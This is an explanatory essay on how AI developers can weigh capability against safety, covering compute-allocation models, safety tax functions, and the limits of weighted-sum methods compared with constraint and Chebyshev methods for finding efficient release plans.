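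On the safety side, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that some research agendas need large amounts of compute, either for scientific work in advance or for better monitoring while a system runs. Those agendas may yield little until compute passes some threshold. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues for strongly diminishing returns instead. It proposes reserving expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which may capture most of the available safety benefit. If the safe agents cost ten times as much and handle 1 percent of tasks, the total cost rises by only 9 percent. The saving depends on the developer recognising the dangerous tasks beforehand.

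Returns also matter when several companies compete. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, finds that the effect of compute prices on safety depends on whether safety or performance has the higher returns to scale.

### Gan's model of one company

Gan's scenario combines diminishing returns to compute with research that speeds itself up. Write $K$ for the company's total compute, and $x$ and $y$ for the shares that go to capability research and safety research. Capability $F$ runs from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts. It grows at the rate

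$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,\sqrt{xK},$$

where $\phi(F)$ measures how much the current model helps with research and rises tenfold between the two milestones. Safety knowledge $S$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\left[\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{y}{0.05}}\right], \qquad \sigma = 0.086 \text{ per month}.$$

The first half in the brackets is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. At the starting safety share of 5 percent, the bracket equals 1. Gan measures knowledge by its effect on hazard, so adding 0.69 to $S$ halves all later hazard, and a month of work at the starting share cuts it by about 8 percent. The hazard itself is

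$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

The term $h(F)$ is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in the world, and $k(F)$ is the danger of each step to a stronger model, however quickly the company takes it. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the total of the second unchanged, but it gives safety knowledge longer to build up.

A frontier between capability and safety knowledge follows from Gan's first two equations, though Gan does not draw it. The table shows how much of each the company would have after 18 months if customers kept 45 percent of compute throughout.

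| Capability research | Safety research | Capability at month 18 | Safety knowledge at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| 37.5% | 17.5% | 0.66 | 2.23 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.44 | 2.67 |
| 12.5% | 42.5% | 0.26 | 3.03 |

Over this range, the frontier is almost straight. Giving up each tenth of the capability scale adds about 0.2 to safety knowledge, which cuts hazard by about 18 percent. The square roots in both formulas would normally bend the frontier outward, but better models make capability research more productive, which roughly cancels the bend. Diminishing returns to compute therefore don't guarantee an outward curve when one of the goods helps to produce itself.

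### Who gives up the compute

Extra safety compute can also come from the compute that serves customers. Gan values their services at each date as the square root of model quality times the compute that serves them, less a small discount for waiting. A regulator chooses the shares over time to minimize total hazard, subject to a cap on the services customers lose. In the main case, the cap is 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the 18 months at full speed, or about two months of average service. A limit on delay also applies but barely affects these results.

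Taking compute for safety research from customers delays no capabilities, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point when that research is finished and its compute becomes free for other uses. Gan compares the two options when capability research has 50 percent of compute, safety research about 15 percent and customers about 35 percent. Moving one more percentage point to safety from capability research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than moving it from customers, because knowledge has more time to accumulate, but it also delays the end of capability research by about three days.

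How much service customers lose from those three days depends on how much of the freed compute they can use. If they can use all of it, finishing raises their share from 35 to 95 percent. They then lose 68 percent more service if the point comes from research than if it comes directly from them, so customers are the better source, even though taking it from them cuts the hazard less. If customers can never use more than 45 percent, finishing brings them little extra compute. Taking the point from research then loses them 6 percent less service and cuts the hazard more, so research is the better source. The better source switches from research to customers once customers can use more than 63.5 percent after the finish.

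The case for cutting research is also stronger when research has a larger share of compute, because losing one percentage point of a large share slows progress less. Gan estimates that cutting research becomes the better choice above a 64 percent share, if customers can use all the freed compute. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. This suggests that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research, although the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use.

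### What the scenario produces

Under the 11.5 percent cap, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, with the extra compute taken from customers. More than a third of all compute goes to safety at the start, and the share returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway up its scale. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the later hazard, and customers lose little from early diversion of compute because models are still weak and the company has fewer chips. A constant safety share within the same cap lowers the probability only to 58 percent.

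Larger caps give more points on a frontier between services and safety. The figures below assume that customers can use all the freed compute and that capability research can also be cut.

| Services customers give up | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 21% |

This frontier bows outward. Giving up one percentage point of services reduces risk by about two points at first, but by only about 0.4 points between the last two rows.

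These results come from a scenario built on judgments, including the AI Futures Project's figures of 75 percent and 18 months. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the probability to 40 percent, which is Gan's interpretation of another of the group's judgments. The tenfold gain in research speed is simply an assumption. The same cap lowers a starting risk of 25 percent to 14 percent, and one of 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The source that requires the smaller sacrifice, customers or research, stays the same because all hazards shrink by the same factor.

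### Safety taxes that vary with capability

A production possibility frontier shows how much safety a company can achieve with its resources, but not how much it needs. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) addresses how much is needed for dangerous technologies in general. A safety tax function gives the effort required to keep a technology safe at each level of capability. Cotton-Barratt measures both capability and safety by the total money or research time spent on them, so a 10 percent safety tax means spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability.

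Some problems need solving only once. Builders can use the same fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings, so the required effort levels off. Others continue, as in computer security, where each change to the underlying systems creates new openings for attack. Most real problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals but always reduce efficiency slightly, and many individual security flaws can be fixed permanently.

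Suppose a developer has spent 100 units on capability and needs 10 on safety, a tax of 10 percent. If the next generation takes another 100 units of capability work and raises the required tax to 50 percent, total safety spending has to reach 100, half of the 200 spent on capability. The developer then needs 90 more units of safety work, and would fall far short by keeping to the old 10 percent rule. If the problem is then solved for good, total capability spending can grow to 1,000 with no further safety work, and the tax falls back to 10 percent.

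Cotton-Barratt expects the tax typically to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. Weak technologies need little protection. In the middle period, developers must pay for both safety research and safeguards, and once the technology matures, they pay only for the safeguards. Whether companies can coordinate to pay the tax probably depends most on how high the peak is, then on how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts. Since no technology is completely safe, Cotton-Barratt also draws a separate curve for each level of acceptable risk. If people understand a problem poorly, as may be true of AI, these curves lie far apart, and a given tax could be ample or much too low.

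In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt argues that AI is unusual because it can change its own safety tax. The required tax rises if AI automates capability research faster than safety research, and falls if it automates safety research faster. Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax will probably peak with mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. Systems about as smart as people would struggle to gain enough power on their own to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time strongly superintelligent systems exist, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of alignment. Between those stages, capability research may be easier to automate than safety research because its results are easier to score.

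The last part of this argument assumes that AI becomes good at the harder conceptual side of safety work. In a reply to the essay, Will Aldred put the chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at 30 or 40 percent, even if it did what its developers intended. Cotton-Barratt answered that safety work needs a narrower skill, reasoning well about questions that have factual answers but can't be tested directly. He said developers could train AI for this on questions whose answers they already know. If Aldred's doubt extends to that narrower skill, the tax could stay high for much longer.

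### Missing measurements

Neither kind of model can guide an actual budget without a number for how much risk a unit of safety research removes. Nobody has measured it, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges, and Gan's own tests show that the results vary widely with it. At the assumed productivity of safety research, devoting a constant 14.5 percent of compute to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If safety research is 50 percent more productive, the probability falls from 51 to 31 percent, but at a quarter of the assumed productivity it falls only from 98 to 97 percent. The starting figures differ because Gan keeps the underlying danger of the models fixed, so less productive safety research also leaves the company less protected at full speed.

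Besides being harmful, waiting for catastrophes would provide little evidence about the hazard. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of two years without a catastrophe is about 79 percent. At half that hazard, it is about 89 percent, so a company that had halved its risk would look much like one that had not. Researchers can count papers or improvements on safety tests, but they would still need to know how those affect the hazard.

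In industries with many producers, economists can estimate a frontier by comparing the inputs and outputs of, for example, hundreds of farms and drawing it around the best performers. There are far fewer leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Even if capability, safety and compute use were unrelated, an average of 3.3 of the five companies would look efficient by chance, because no other company did at least as well on all three. With 100 companies, only about 14 would. Most of a frontier drawn around five companies could therefore be due to chance.

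Pooling several years of data would add observations, but the frontier moves each year as methods improve. The five companies also hire each other's staff and learn from each other's published work, so their results are not independent.

The data are poor as well. Epoch AI has only outside estimates of how much compute each of the five uses for research and development and how much for running models. Its separate breakdown of spending covers only Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Neither source shows safety research separately. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share from companies' publications, but describes the link between that share and the real one as dubious. Even companies' own records would depend on how an accountant labelled safety work that also makes models more capable. Individual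 models are easier to test and far more numerous than companies, so researchers have measured trade-offs in models instead, using test scores in place of the probability of catastrophe.

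## Why weighted sums miss some efficient options

Staged release is efficient, but no weighted sum selects it, so an analyst who searches for options by varying the weights will never find it. Staged release lies on a non-convex stretch of the frontier, and weighted sums miss the efficient options on any such stretch.

### Sliding a line across the options

Plot the options with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. All the points with the same weighted sum $V$ lie on the straight line

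$$w_c\,c + w_s\,s = V,$$

which falls by $w_c/w_s$ points of safety for each point of capability. Raising $V$ slides the line up and to the right without turning it. To maximize the weighted sum, slide the line as far as it will go while it still touches a feasible option. The option that it touches last is the winner. An efficient option that wins under at least one choice of non-negative weights is a supported option.

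If both weights are positive, the option with the highest weighted sum is always efficient. Cordone proves this by contradiction. If another option dominated the winner, it would score at least as high on both attributes and higher on at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher than the winner's, which is impossible. The proof fails if a weight is zero. A plan with full safeguards that let in a few users would dominate the full hold, but the two would tie if capability had zero weight.

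The next result explains the missing plan. Let $a$ and $b$ be two feasible options, and let $m = ta + (1-t)b$ be a point on the straight line between them, with $t$ between 0 and 1. If $m$ is better than an option $x$ on both attributes, then for any non-negative weights that are not both zero,

$$V(x) < V(m) = t\,V(a) + (1-t)\,V(b) \le \max\{V(a), V(b)\}.$$

The first step holds because $m$ has more of everything that counts. The last step holds because an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. So either $a$ or $b$ beats $x$ whatever the weights, even if $m$ isn't feasible. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) gives the general result that, for any number of attributes, weighted sums miss every efficient option that a mix of other efficient options dominates.

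If the feasible set is convex, the search can in principle find every efficient option. For any efficient option $x$, the points that are better on both attributes fill a quadrant above and to the right of $x$, and none of them is feasible. The quadrant and the feasible set are both convex and have no point in common, so a straight line through $x$ separates them. This line can't slope upward, because it would then cut into the quadrant. It is therefore a line of equal score for some non-negative weights, and $x$ has the highest score under those weights. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which deals with where to place material in a structure, states the result under a slightly weaker condition. The set only has to be convex after adding every point that is worse than some feasible one, so dents in the part of the set that nobody would choose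 don't matter.

On the quarter circle $c^2 + s^2 = 1$ from the compute example, an analyst who tries only positive weights finds every point on the curve except its two end points. The developer puts everything into capability only if safety has a weight of exactly zero, because the first small gain in safety requires giving up almost no capability. The same holds at the other end, with safety and capability swapped.

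### The release example

Let $w$ be the weight on capability and $1-w$ the weight on safety. Release now scores $100w$ and the full hold scores $100(1-w)$. One of them always scores at least 50, because $w$ and $1-w$ can't both be below one half. Staged release scores 45 at every weight, so it never has the highest score.

| Weight on capability | Release now | Staged release | Full hold |
|---|---|---|---|
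| 0.2 | 20 | 45 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 45 | 20 |

Staged release comes second at most weights and never wins, so an analyst who records only the winners never sees it. The winner switches from the full hold to release now at a weight of 0.5, but this doesn't show that a plan is missing, because the same switch would occur if the developer had no plan in between or only bad ones. The analyst would have to look for the missing plan in some other way.

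A slightly better staged plan, scoring 52 on both attributes, would be supported, but it would have the highest weighted sum only at weights between 0.48 and 0.52. An analyst who tried only a few weights could easily miss it.

### Even weights, uneven options

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for why weighted sums miss some efficient options on non-convex frontiers, a failure they described as already well known. They also explained why evenly spaced weights produce solutions that bunch together on some parts of the frontier and leave others nearly empty, a problem that analysts had often noticed and that arises even on convex frontiers.

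This happens because the weights set the slope of the sliding line, which stops where the frontier has the same slope. Where the frontier bends sharply, its slope changes a lot over a short distance, so many different weights lead to almost the same option. A nearly straight stretch has almost the same slope throughout, so a tiny change in the weights can move the chosen option from one end to the other.

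Gan's scenario has a nearly straight frontier of this kind, and giving up a tenth of the capability scale adds about 0.2 to safety knowledge. If a developer values a unit of capability at 2.2 units of safety knowledge, the best of the four budgets described earlier gives capability research 50 percent of compute, but at 1.8 units the best budget gives it only 12.5 percent. An analyst who tried weights on capability of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would find these two budgets but miss the two in between. If a developer fixes its weights in advance, a modest error in the exchange rate could change the share for capability research by a factor of four.

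Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, propose a correction that keeps the weighted sum and changes only the choice of weights. Their program solves the problem for a few weights and measures the distance between each solution and the next. It adds up the distances to estimate how far along the frontier each weight's solution lies, picks new weights that should divide the frontier into equal lengths, and repeats. In tests that included training language models on competing goals, this method covered the frontier more evenly than other methods with the same training budget. Evenness depends on the units, though, so doubling the safety scale changes the distances and the weights that the program picks. The correction also can't reach a non-convex stretch of the frontier, because no choice of weights makes the options there optimal.

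### Searching for options and stating a preference

These problems make a weighted sum a worse way to find options, but it may still accurately describe what a developer wants. A developer whose exchange rate is constant loses nothing by never seeing staged release, because it would prefer one of the extremes.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, illustrate the difference with a mine. Different plans yield different amounts of several minerals, and the price of each mineral changes daily. If the owner wants money, the prices are the weights, and the owner needs only the supported plans, since one of them will be best whatever the prices are. Now suppose there are two minerals and three sites. Two sites are each rich in a different mineral, and the third has a modest amount of both. The owner may prefer the third site because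 it partly satisfies two clients with different interests, even if no prices would make it the most profitable. Roijers and colleagues conclude that this owner has a nonlinear preference, whether or not the owner could write it down.

A developer that prefers staged release is in the same position, and it can still use a score. The multiplicative utility built from the lottery questions ranks staged release first. Even a plain sum can select staged release if the developer first puts each attribute on a curved scale. With scores from 0 to 1, equal weights and square roots,

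$$u = \tfrac12\sqrt{c} + \tfrac12\sqrt{s},$$

staged release scores 0.67 and each extreme scores 0.50. Cordone explains this through the shape of the indifference curves, which bend and can therefore reach into a non-convex stretch where a straight line can't. So the trouble comes from adding up raw scores at a constant rate, and a developer doesn't have to give up on scoring to avoid it.

Critics of weighted sums in AI training sometimes treat the two issues as one. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls it a "scalar fallacy" to collapse several rewards into one weighted total. It objects that weighted sums can't recover the non-convex parts of the frontier, and that a high enough score for helpfulness can make up for a severe safety violation. Only the first objection depends on the frontier's shape, and it would disappear if the frontier were convex. On the quarter circle, which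 is convex, weights can reach every option, but a developer that weighted capability ten times as heavily as safety would still end up with about 0.995 of capability and 0.10 of safety. If it thinks no amount of capability could justify so little safety, it needs a limit or a nonlinear score.

### Does mixing repair the frontier?

One reply is that the gap in the release example isn't real, because a coin toss between release now and the full hold averages (50, 50). If lotteries count as options and only averages matter, staged release isn't efficient.

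The theory of sequential decisions supports this reply. In that theory, a "policy" is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that random policies can reach combinations of average scores that no deterministic policy can. With a single objective, though, randomizing never improves on the best deterministic policy.

A developer with a constant exchange rate in effect has one objective, the weighted total, so the single-objective result limits what mixing can do for them. With equal weights, the coin toss and the two plans it chooses between are each worth 50. With any other weights, one of the plans is better than the toss. The toss is therefore supported, but only as one of many options that tie, and maximizing a weighted sum is never a reason to pick it over the others. An analyst who wants a particular mix has to choose the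 proportions on some other basis.

Mixing could matter more to a developer whose preferences are nonlinear, but then the order of the calculation matters. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) covers both possible orders. The developer can average the attributes first and then apply its utility, or it can apply its utility to each outcome and then average. With the multiplicative utility, the results fall on opposite sides of staged release:

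| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Coin toss, averaging the attributes first | 0.35 |
| Staged release | 0.30 |
| Coin toss, scoring each outcome first | 0.20 |

For a single release, only 0.20 makes sense, because the developer gets either a model released with the weakest safeguards or a model that nobody can use, and it scores each at 0.20. It never gets (50, 50). *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* makes the related point that mixed policies produce the desired averages only after many runs. Roijers and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to mixed policies in some cases, such as tossing a coin to decide how to treat a patient.

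Averaging the attributes first becomes reasonable when the developer makes many small, separate decisions. Suppose it has $n$ equally important products, tosses a coin for each, and cares about average capability and average safety across all of them. Its expected utility is then

$$0.35 - \frac{0.15}{n}.$$

The expected utility of flipping a separate coin for each product is 0.20 with one product and 0.275 with two. It exceeds that of staged release at four products, where it is about 0.31, and approaches 0.35 as the number grows. The developer doesn't need the coins, because with two products it can release one and hold the other, which gives (50, 50) for certain and a utility of 0.35. As the number of products grows, the developer can reach more points along the line between the extremes, and the gap in the frontier closes.

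This argument depends on safety averaging across products, which is plausible for harms that grow in proportion to use, such as wrong answers to customers, but much less plausible for catastrophes. If an attacker can design a weapon with a single unguarded model, holding back the other product does not prevent the attack. The half-and-half plan might then have a safety score close to 0 instead of 50, and staged release would be efficient again.

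### Random policies in language models

Language models seem to be a good case for averaging because they normally choose their words at random from a probability distribution and answer huge numbers of requests. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) includes a proof that the set of average scores is convex if policies can be random. An average score depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Averaging the frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of a third policy, whose scores lie on the straight line between theirs. Weighted sums can therefore find every efficient policy, although, as with the coin toss, some only tie for the highest weighted sum. The proof doesn't carry over to deterministic policies.

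Jiang and colleagues report a stronger result for a common way of training language models, in which the developer penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. The penalty makes the frontier curve outward, so each set of weights has exactly one best option and varying the weights covers the whole frontier. This seems to rule out non-convex stretches in one of the main uses of weights.

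However, the guarantee covers only average reward minus the penalty, and a developer may care about something else, such as whether a model passes a safety test. It also requires training to find the best possible policy, but a real network has limited capacity, and training may stop at a policy that is only locally best. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) finds that weighted sums generally can't reach the whole frontier when researchers train one network on several tasks. It proposes choosing at random between two trained networks, which makes the expected losses an average of the two networks' losses and fills in the frontier. A company could do something similar by sending some requests to a permissive model and the rest to a cautious one.

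### Lotteries that every stakeholder accepts

Mixing may also help when several people each have a veto. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study AI deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder, such as a safety team or a compliance group, finds them acceptable. Each stakeholder has a utility for each option and a minimum standard, and accepts a lottery if its expected utility meets the standard. In their example, three stakeholders consider three options:

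| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Every option falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum. But all three stakeholders accept a lottery that gives option 1 a 25 percent chance, option 2 a 60 percent chance and option 3 a 15 percent chance.

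In practice, nobody knows these utilities, so Choo and colleagues designed a procedure that uses only stakeholders' answers about whether they would accept a given lottery. The program offers a lottery to each stakeholder in turn until one refuses. It then finds the exact boundary between the lotteries that stakeholder would accept and those they would reject. To do this, it mixes an option the stakeholder accepts with one they reject, and narrows down the proportions at which the answer changes. After a few such comparisons, it has the whole boundary and proposes a new lottery that respects every boundary found so far. It stops when everyone accepts or when no lottery could satisfy all the boundaries. Some stakeholders may never need to be questioned in detail, because they accept whatever the others can agree on.

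A proof that no lottery works is also useful. If two stakeholders each insist on at least a 60 percent chance of a different option, no odds can satisfy both. Choo and colleagues suggest that the developer should then change the available options, for example by adding safeguards or a safer operating mode.

Expected utility may not be the right way for stakeholders to judge a release. Suppose a product team insists on an average capability of at least 48 and a safety team insists on an average safety of at least 48. Both would reject staged release, which scores 45 on each measure, and accept the coin toss, which averages 50 on each. If the coin toss selects release now, the safety team will have approved a plan that led to a safety score of 0. This is consistent if the team's utility is proportional to the safety score. But a team whose job is to stop unsafe releases would probably want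 the model that the company actually releases to meet the standard.

The framework can represent such a team by giving both staged release and the full hold a utility of 1, giving release now a utility of 0, and setting the team's minimum at 1. The team would then refuse any lottery with a chance of release now, however small. If enough stakeholders are like this, lotteries add little, and the company must again look for a single plan that everyone accepts. Choo and colleagues describe release checks in which one critical failure is enough to block deployment, which seems closer to this kind of veto than to a limit on average risk.

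The other illustration is more persuasive. A company could send 90 percent of its traffic to a high-performance but riskier model and 10 percent to a very robust one, so that total risk stays within everyone's limits. This works for harms that add up over many requests, but it does little against a determined attacker. If the company picks a model at random for each request, an attacker has a 99 percent chance of reaching the riskier model within two tries.

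### Where non-convex stretches could come from

The most common reason weighted sums miss efficient options is probably that there are only a few options to choose from. *ParetoChat* (2026) notes that weighted sums can miss efficient points in discrete feasible sets as well as in non-convex ones. Cordone gives a small example that amounts to connecting three sites by building two of three possible links. Each link has two kinds of cost, and the three possible networks cost (4, 23), (7, 21) and (9, 18). All three are efficient. But the straight line between the first and last networks passes through (7, 20), which has a lower second cost than the middle network, so no weights select the middle network, although Cordone thinks it could be a good compromise. A developer choosing among a few release plans can easily face the same problem, but may be able to avoid it by designing more plans, such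 as opening the model to more vetted users or removing only its most dangerous abilities.

Safeguards that work only above some threshold are another likely cause. Suppose a filter blocks a fixed share of attempts to misuse a model, and an attacker can make 20 independent attempts. The attacker fails only if the filter blocks all 20.

| Share of attempts blocked | Chance that the attacker fails |
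|---|---|
| 91% | 15% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Suppose also that each extra percentage point of blocking reduces usefulness by the same amount, because the filter stops more harmless requests. Compared with the loosest setting, the 95 percent setting loses half as much usefulness as the 99 percent setting but provides less than a third of the extra protection. Halfway along the straight line between the loosest and strictest settings, the attacker would fail 48 percent of the time. The attacker fails less often than that at the 95 percent setting, so this setting lies in a non-convex stretch of the frontier. A weighted sum would choose one of the two ends.

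How a company mixes the loose and strict filters can also matter as much as the proportions. If it picks one at random for each request, each attempt has a 95 percent chance of being blocked, and the attacker fails 36 percent of the time, the same as with the middle setting. If it permanently assigns each user to one of the two filters, attackers fail 48 percent of the time on average, at least until they learn to open several accounts.

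Fixed costs and increasing returns can have the same effect on a compute budget. Alternating between safety and capability, a form of mixing over time, gets around some of these cases. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case with a choice in each period between payoffs of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two beats always taking (1, 1) on both objectives if a payoff one period later is worth more than half as much as one today. But a developer can't alternate between releasing a model and not releasing it, especially once outsiders have copies of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

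Evidence from machine learning is mixed on how much the missing options matter in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compares weighted sums with a method that can reach non-convex parts of the frontier, on the task of editing neural networks to reduce bias. The two methods produced similar frontiers on the Adult data set, which contains census records, although the alternative covered much of the frontier with fewer runs. Bias in census predictions is very different from catastrophic risk, and the editing networks were tested on data they had not seen, where a theoretical advantage in training may disappear. In contrast, weighted sums were ineffective on the highly non-convex frontiers in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems about dividing up resources. The method that performed best on those frontiers scored each option by a slightly smoothed version of its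 largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point.

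## Methods that can reach every efficient option

A weighted sum cannot select staged release, but several other methods can. Each requires different information from the developer and can fail in a different way.

### Setting a minimum

In the constraint method, the developer chooses a minimum safety score $\varepsilon$ and solves

$$\max_x\; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x) \ge \varepsilon.$$

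With a minimum of 40, the "release now" option fails. Staged release, the clumsy plan and the full hold qualify, and staged release wins because its capability of 45 is the highest of the three.

The same method can find any efficient option $x$ if the developer sets the minimum at $x$'s own safety score. Every option that qualifies is then at least as safe as $x$. None can also be more capable, because it would then dominate $x$, and no option dominates an efficient one. This argument doesn't depend on the frontier's shape, so the method also works where the frontier is non-convex.

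Ties can cause trouble. Suppose the developer adds a second staged plan with a capability of 45 and a safety score of only 42. Both staged plans meet the minimum of 40 and have the same capability, so the method might return the less safe one. Analysts call such an option weakly efficient, meaning that no other option beats it on every attribute at once, although one may beat it on safety and tie on capability. The usual solution, which *ParetoChat* sets out, is to add a very small reward for safety:

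$$\max_x\; c(x) + \rho\,s(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x) \ge \varepsilon.$$

With $\rho = 0.001$, staged release scores 45.045 and the less safe version scores 45.042. A large $\rho$ would make the method behave like the weighted sum again. At $\rho = 2$, the full hold would beat staged release by 200 to 135.

The choice can be very sensitive to the minimum. If the developer raises it from 40 to 46, only the full hold qualifies, and capability falls from 45 to 0. The drop is this large because the developer has no plan between staged release and the full hold. On the quarter-circle frontier from the compute example, raising the minimum from 0.45 to 0.46 lowers capability only from 0.893 to 0.888. A developer with few plans should therefore try several minimums before committing to one, and look for new plans wherever a small change in the minimum causes a large change in the outcome.

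When the minimum safety score is only slightly below an option's true score, measurement error can lead a developer to reject the option wrongly. Suppose the true safety score of staged release is 45, and the developer's tests have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer would wrongly reject staged release about 5 percent of the time if the minimum were 40, and about 37 percent of the time if it were 44.

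The constraint method also gives almost no credit for safety above the minimum. With a minimum of 40, it ranks a plan with a capability score of 46 and a safety score of 40 above one with a capability score of 45 and a safety score of 90. Few developers would want that ranking, and a tie-breaking term of 0.001 is much too small to change it. A developer would notice the problem if it compared the results for several minimums, since the second plan ranks first at any minimum from 41 to 90.

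### Measuring from an ideal point

The Chebyshev method starts from an ideal point, which combines the best score on each attribute even though no option achieves them all. For each option, the analyst multiplies the gap on each attribute by a weight and keeps only the larger result. The winner is the option for which this number is smallest:

$$\min_x\; \max\{\,w_c\,(100 - c(x)),\; w_s\,(100 - s(x))\,\}.$$

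With the ideal at (100, 100) and both weights equal to 1, staged release wins:

| Release plan | Capability gap | Safety gap | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged release | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Hold for full safeguards | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Clumsy staged plan | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the two weights add up to 1, staged release wins whenever the weight on capability is between about 0.35 and 0.65.

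To find a particular efficient option $x$, the analyst can set each weight to 1 divided by $x$'s gap on that attribute, so that both weighted gaps equal 1. An option with a smaller maximum weighted gap would have to be closer to the ideal on both attributes. It would then dominate $x$, which is impossible because $x$ is efficient. The ideal point must be slightly better than any achievable score, such as (101, 101), because "release now" has no capability gap from (100, 100) and its weight would require dividing by zero.

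In *Computing Tchebychev weight space decomposition for multiobjective discrete optimization problems*, Perini, Helfrich and colleagues map which weights select which option. In one example with three objectives and 69 efficient outcomes, the map for weighted sums contains only 20 of them, while the map for the Chebyshev method contains all 69. The maps also show how robust a choice is. If an option is selected only in a tiny region of the map, a small change in the weights would replace it, and Perini and colleagues suggest that decision makers may want to avoid such options.

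The Chebyshev method can also return a weakly efficient option, because it ignores every gap except the largest. Suppose the developer improves staged release so that its capability rises from 45 to 50 while its safety stays at 45. The larger gap is 55 for both versions, so they tie, although the new version dominates the old one. Analysts break the tie by adding a small multiple of the sum of the weighted gaps:

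$$\min_x\; \max\{\,w_c\,(100 - c),\; w_s\,(100 - s)\,\} + \rho\,[\,w_c\,(100 - c) + w_s\,(100 - s)\,].$$

With $\rho = 0.001$ and equal weights, the old version scores 55.110 and the new one scores 55.105, so the new one wins.

The developer can also replace the ideal with a reference point made up of the scores it hopes for. Suppose it hopes for 60 on both attributes, which no plan achieves. The method still selects staged release, which falls short by 15 on each attribute, while each extreme falls short by 60 on one. This is more useful than learning only that no plan qualifies, but the method does not enforce the hoped-for scores as minimums. If the developer hopes for a capability score of 100 and a safety score of 40, release misses the safety target by 40 and staged release misses the capability target by 55. With equal weights, the method selects release, although staged release meets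 the safety target. A developer that will not accept a safety score below 40 has to impose that as a separate constraint.

### Higher powers, perpendiculars and adaptive weights

Compromise programming includes both the weighted sum and the Chebyshev method as special cases. The analyst raises each weighted gap to a power $p$ before adding:

$$\min_x\; \Big[(w_c\,(100 - c))^p + (w_s\,(100 - s))^p\Big]^{1/p}.$$

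At $p = 1$ this ranks options as a weighted sum does, and as $p$ grows, the largest gap counts for more. With equal weights of 1, each extreme scores 100 at every power. Staged release scores 110 at $p = 1$ and about 78 at $p = 2$. It beats the extremes at any power above about 1.16. If it were rated 10 on each attribute, it would need a power above about 6.6. The analyst therefore has to guess how far the frontier bends inward, or try several powers. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) evaluated compromise programming on engineering design problems, along with a new method that uses exponential functions of the objectives.

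Das and Dennis, who explained why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced solutions, proposed normal boundary intersection in 1998. With two attributes, the analyst draws a straight line between the two extreme options and marks evenly spaced points on it. From each point, the computer searches at right angles to the line for the furthest option in the direction of better scores. In the release example, the perpendicular through (50, 50) passes through both staged release and the clumsy plan, and the method selects staged release because it is further in that direction. Both options lie on the worse side of the line, so the search must also be able to move towards worse scores.

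The perpendicular through (75, 25) passes through none of the four plans. The method therefore suits choices that vary continuously, such as a compute budget, better than a short list of release plans. It can also return a dominated option if the edge of the feasible set folds back on itself, so the analyst has to check the results for dominance.

Kim and de Weck's adaptive weighted sum method (2005) begins with an ordinary search over weights. The analyst then looks for long gaps between neighbouring solutions and searches each gap again with extra constraints. In the release example, the first search finds only release now and the full hold. The analyst might then require at least 10 on both attributes, which rules out both of these extremes. Of the two plans left, staged release has the higher weighted sum for any positive weights.

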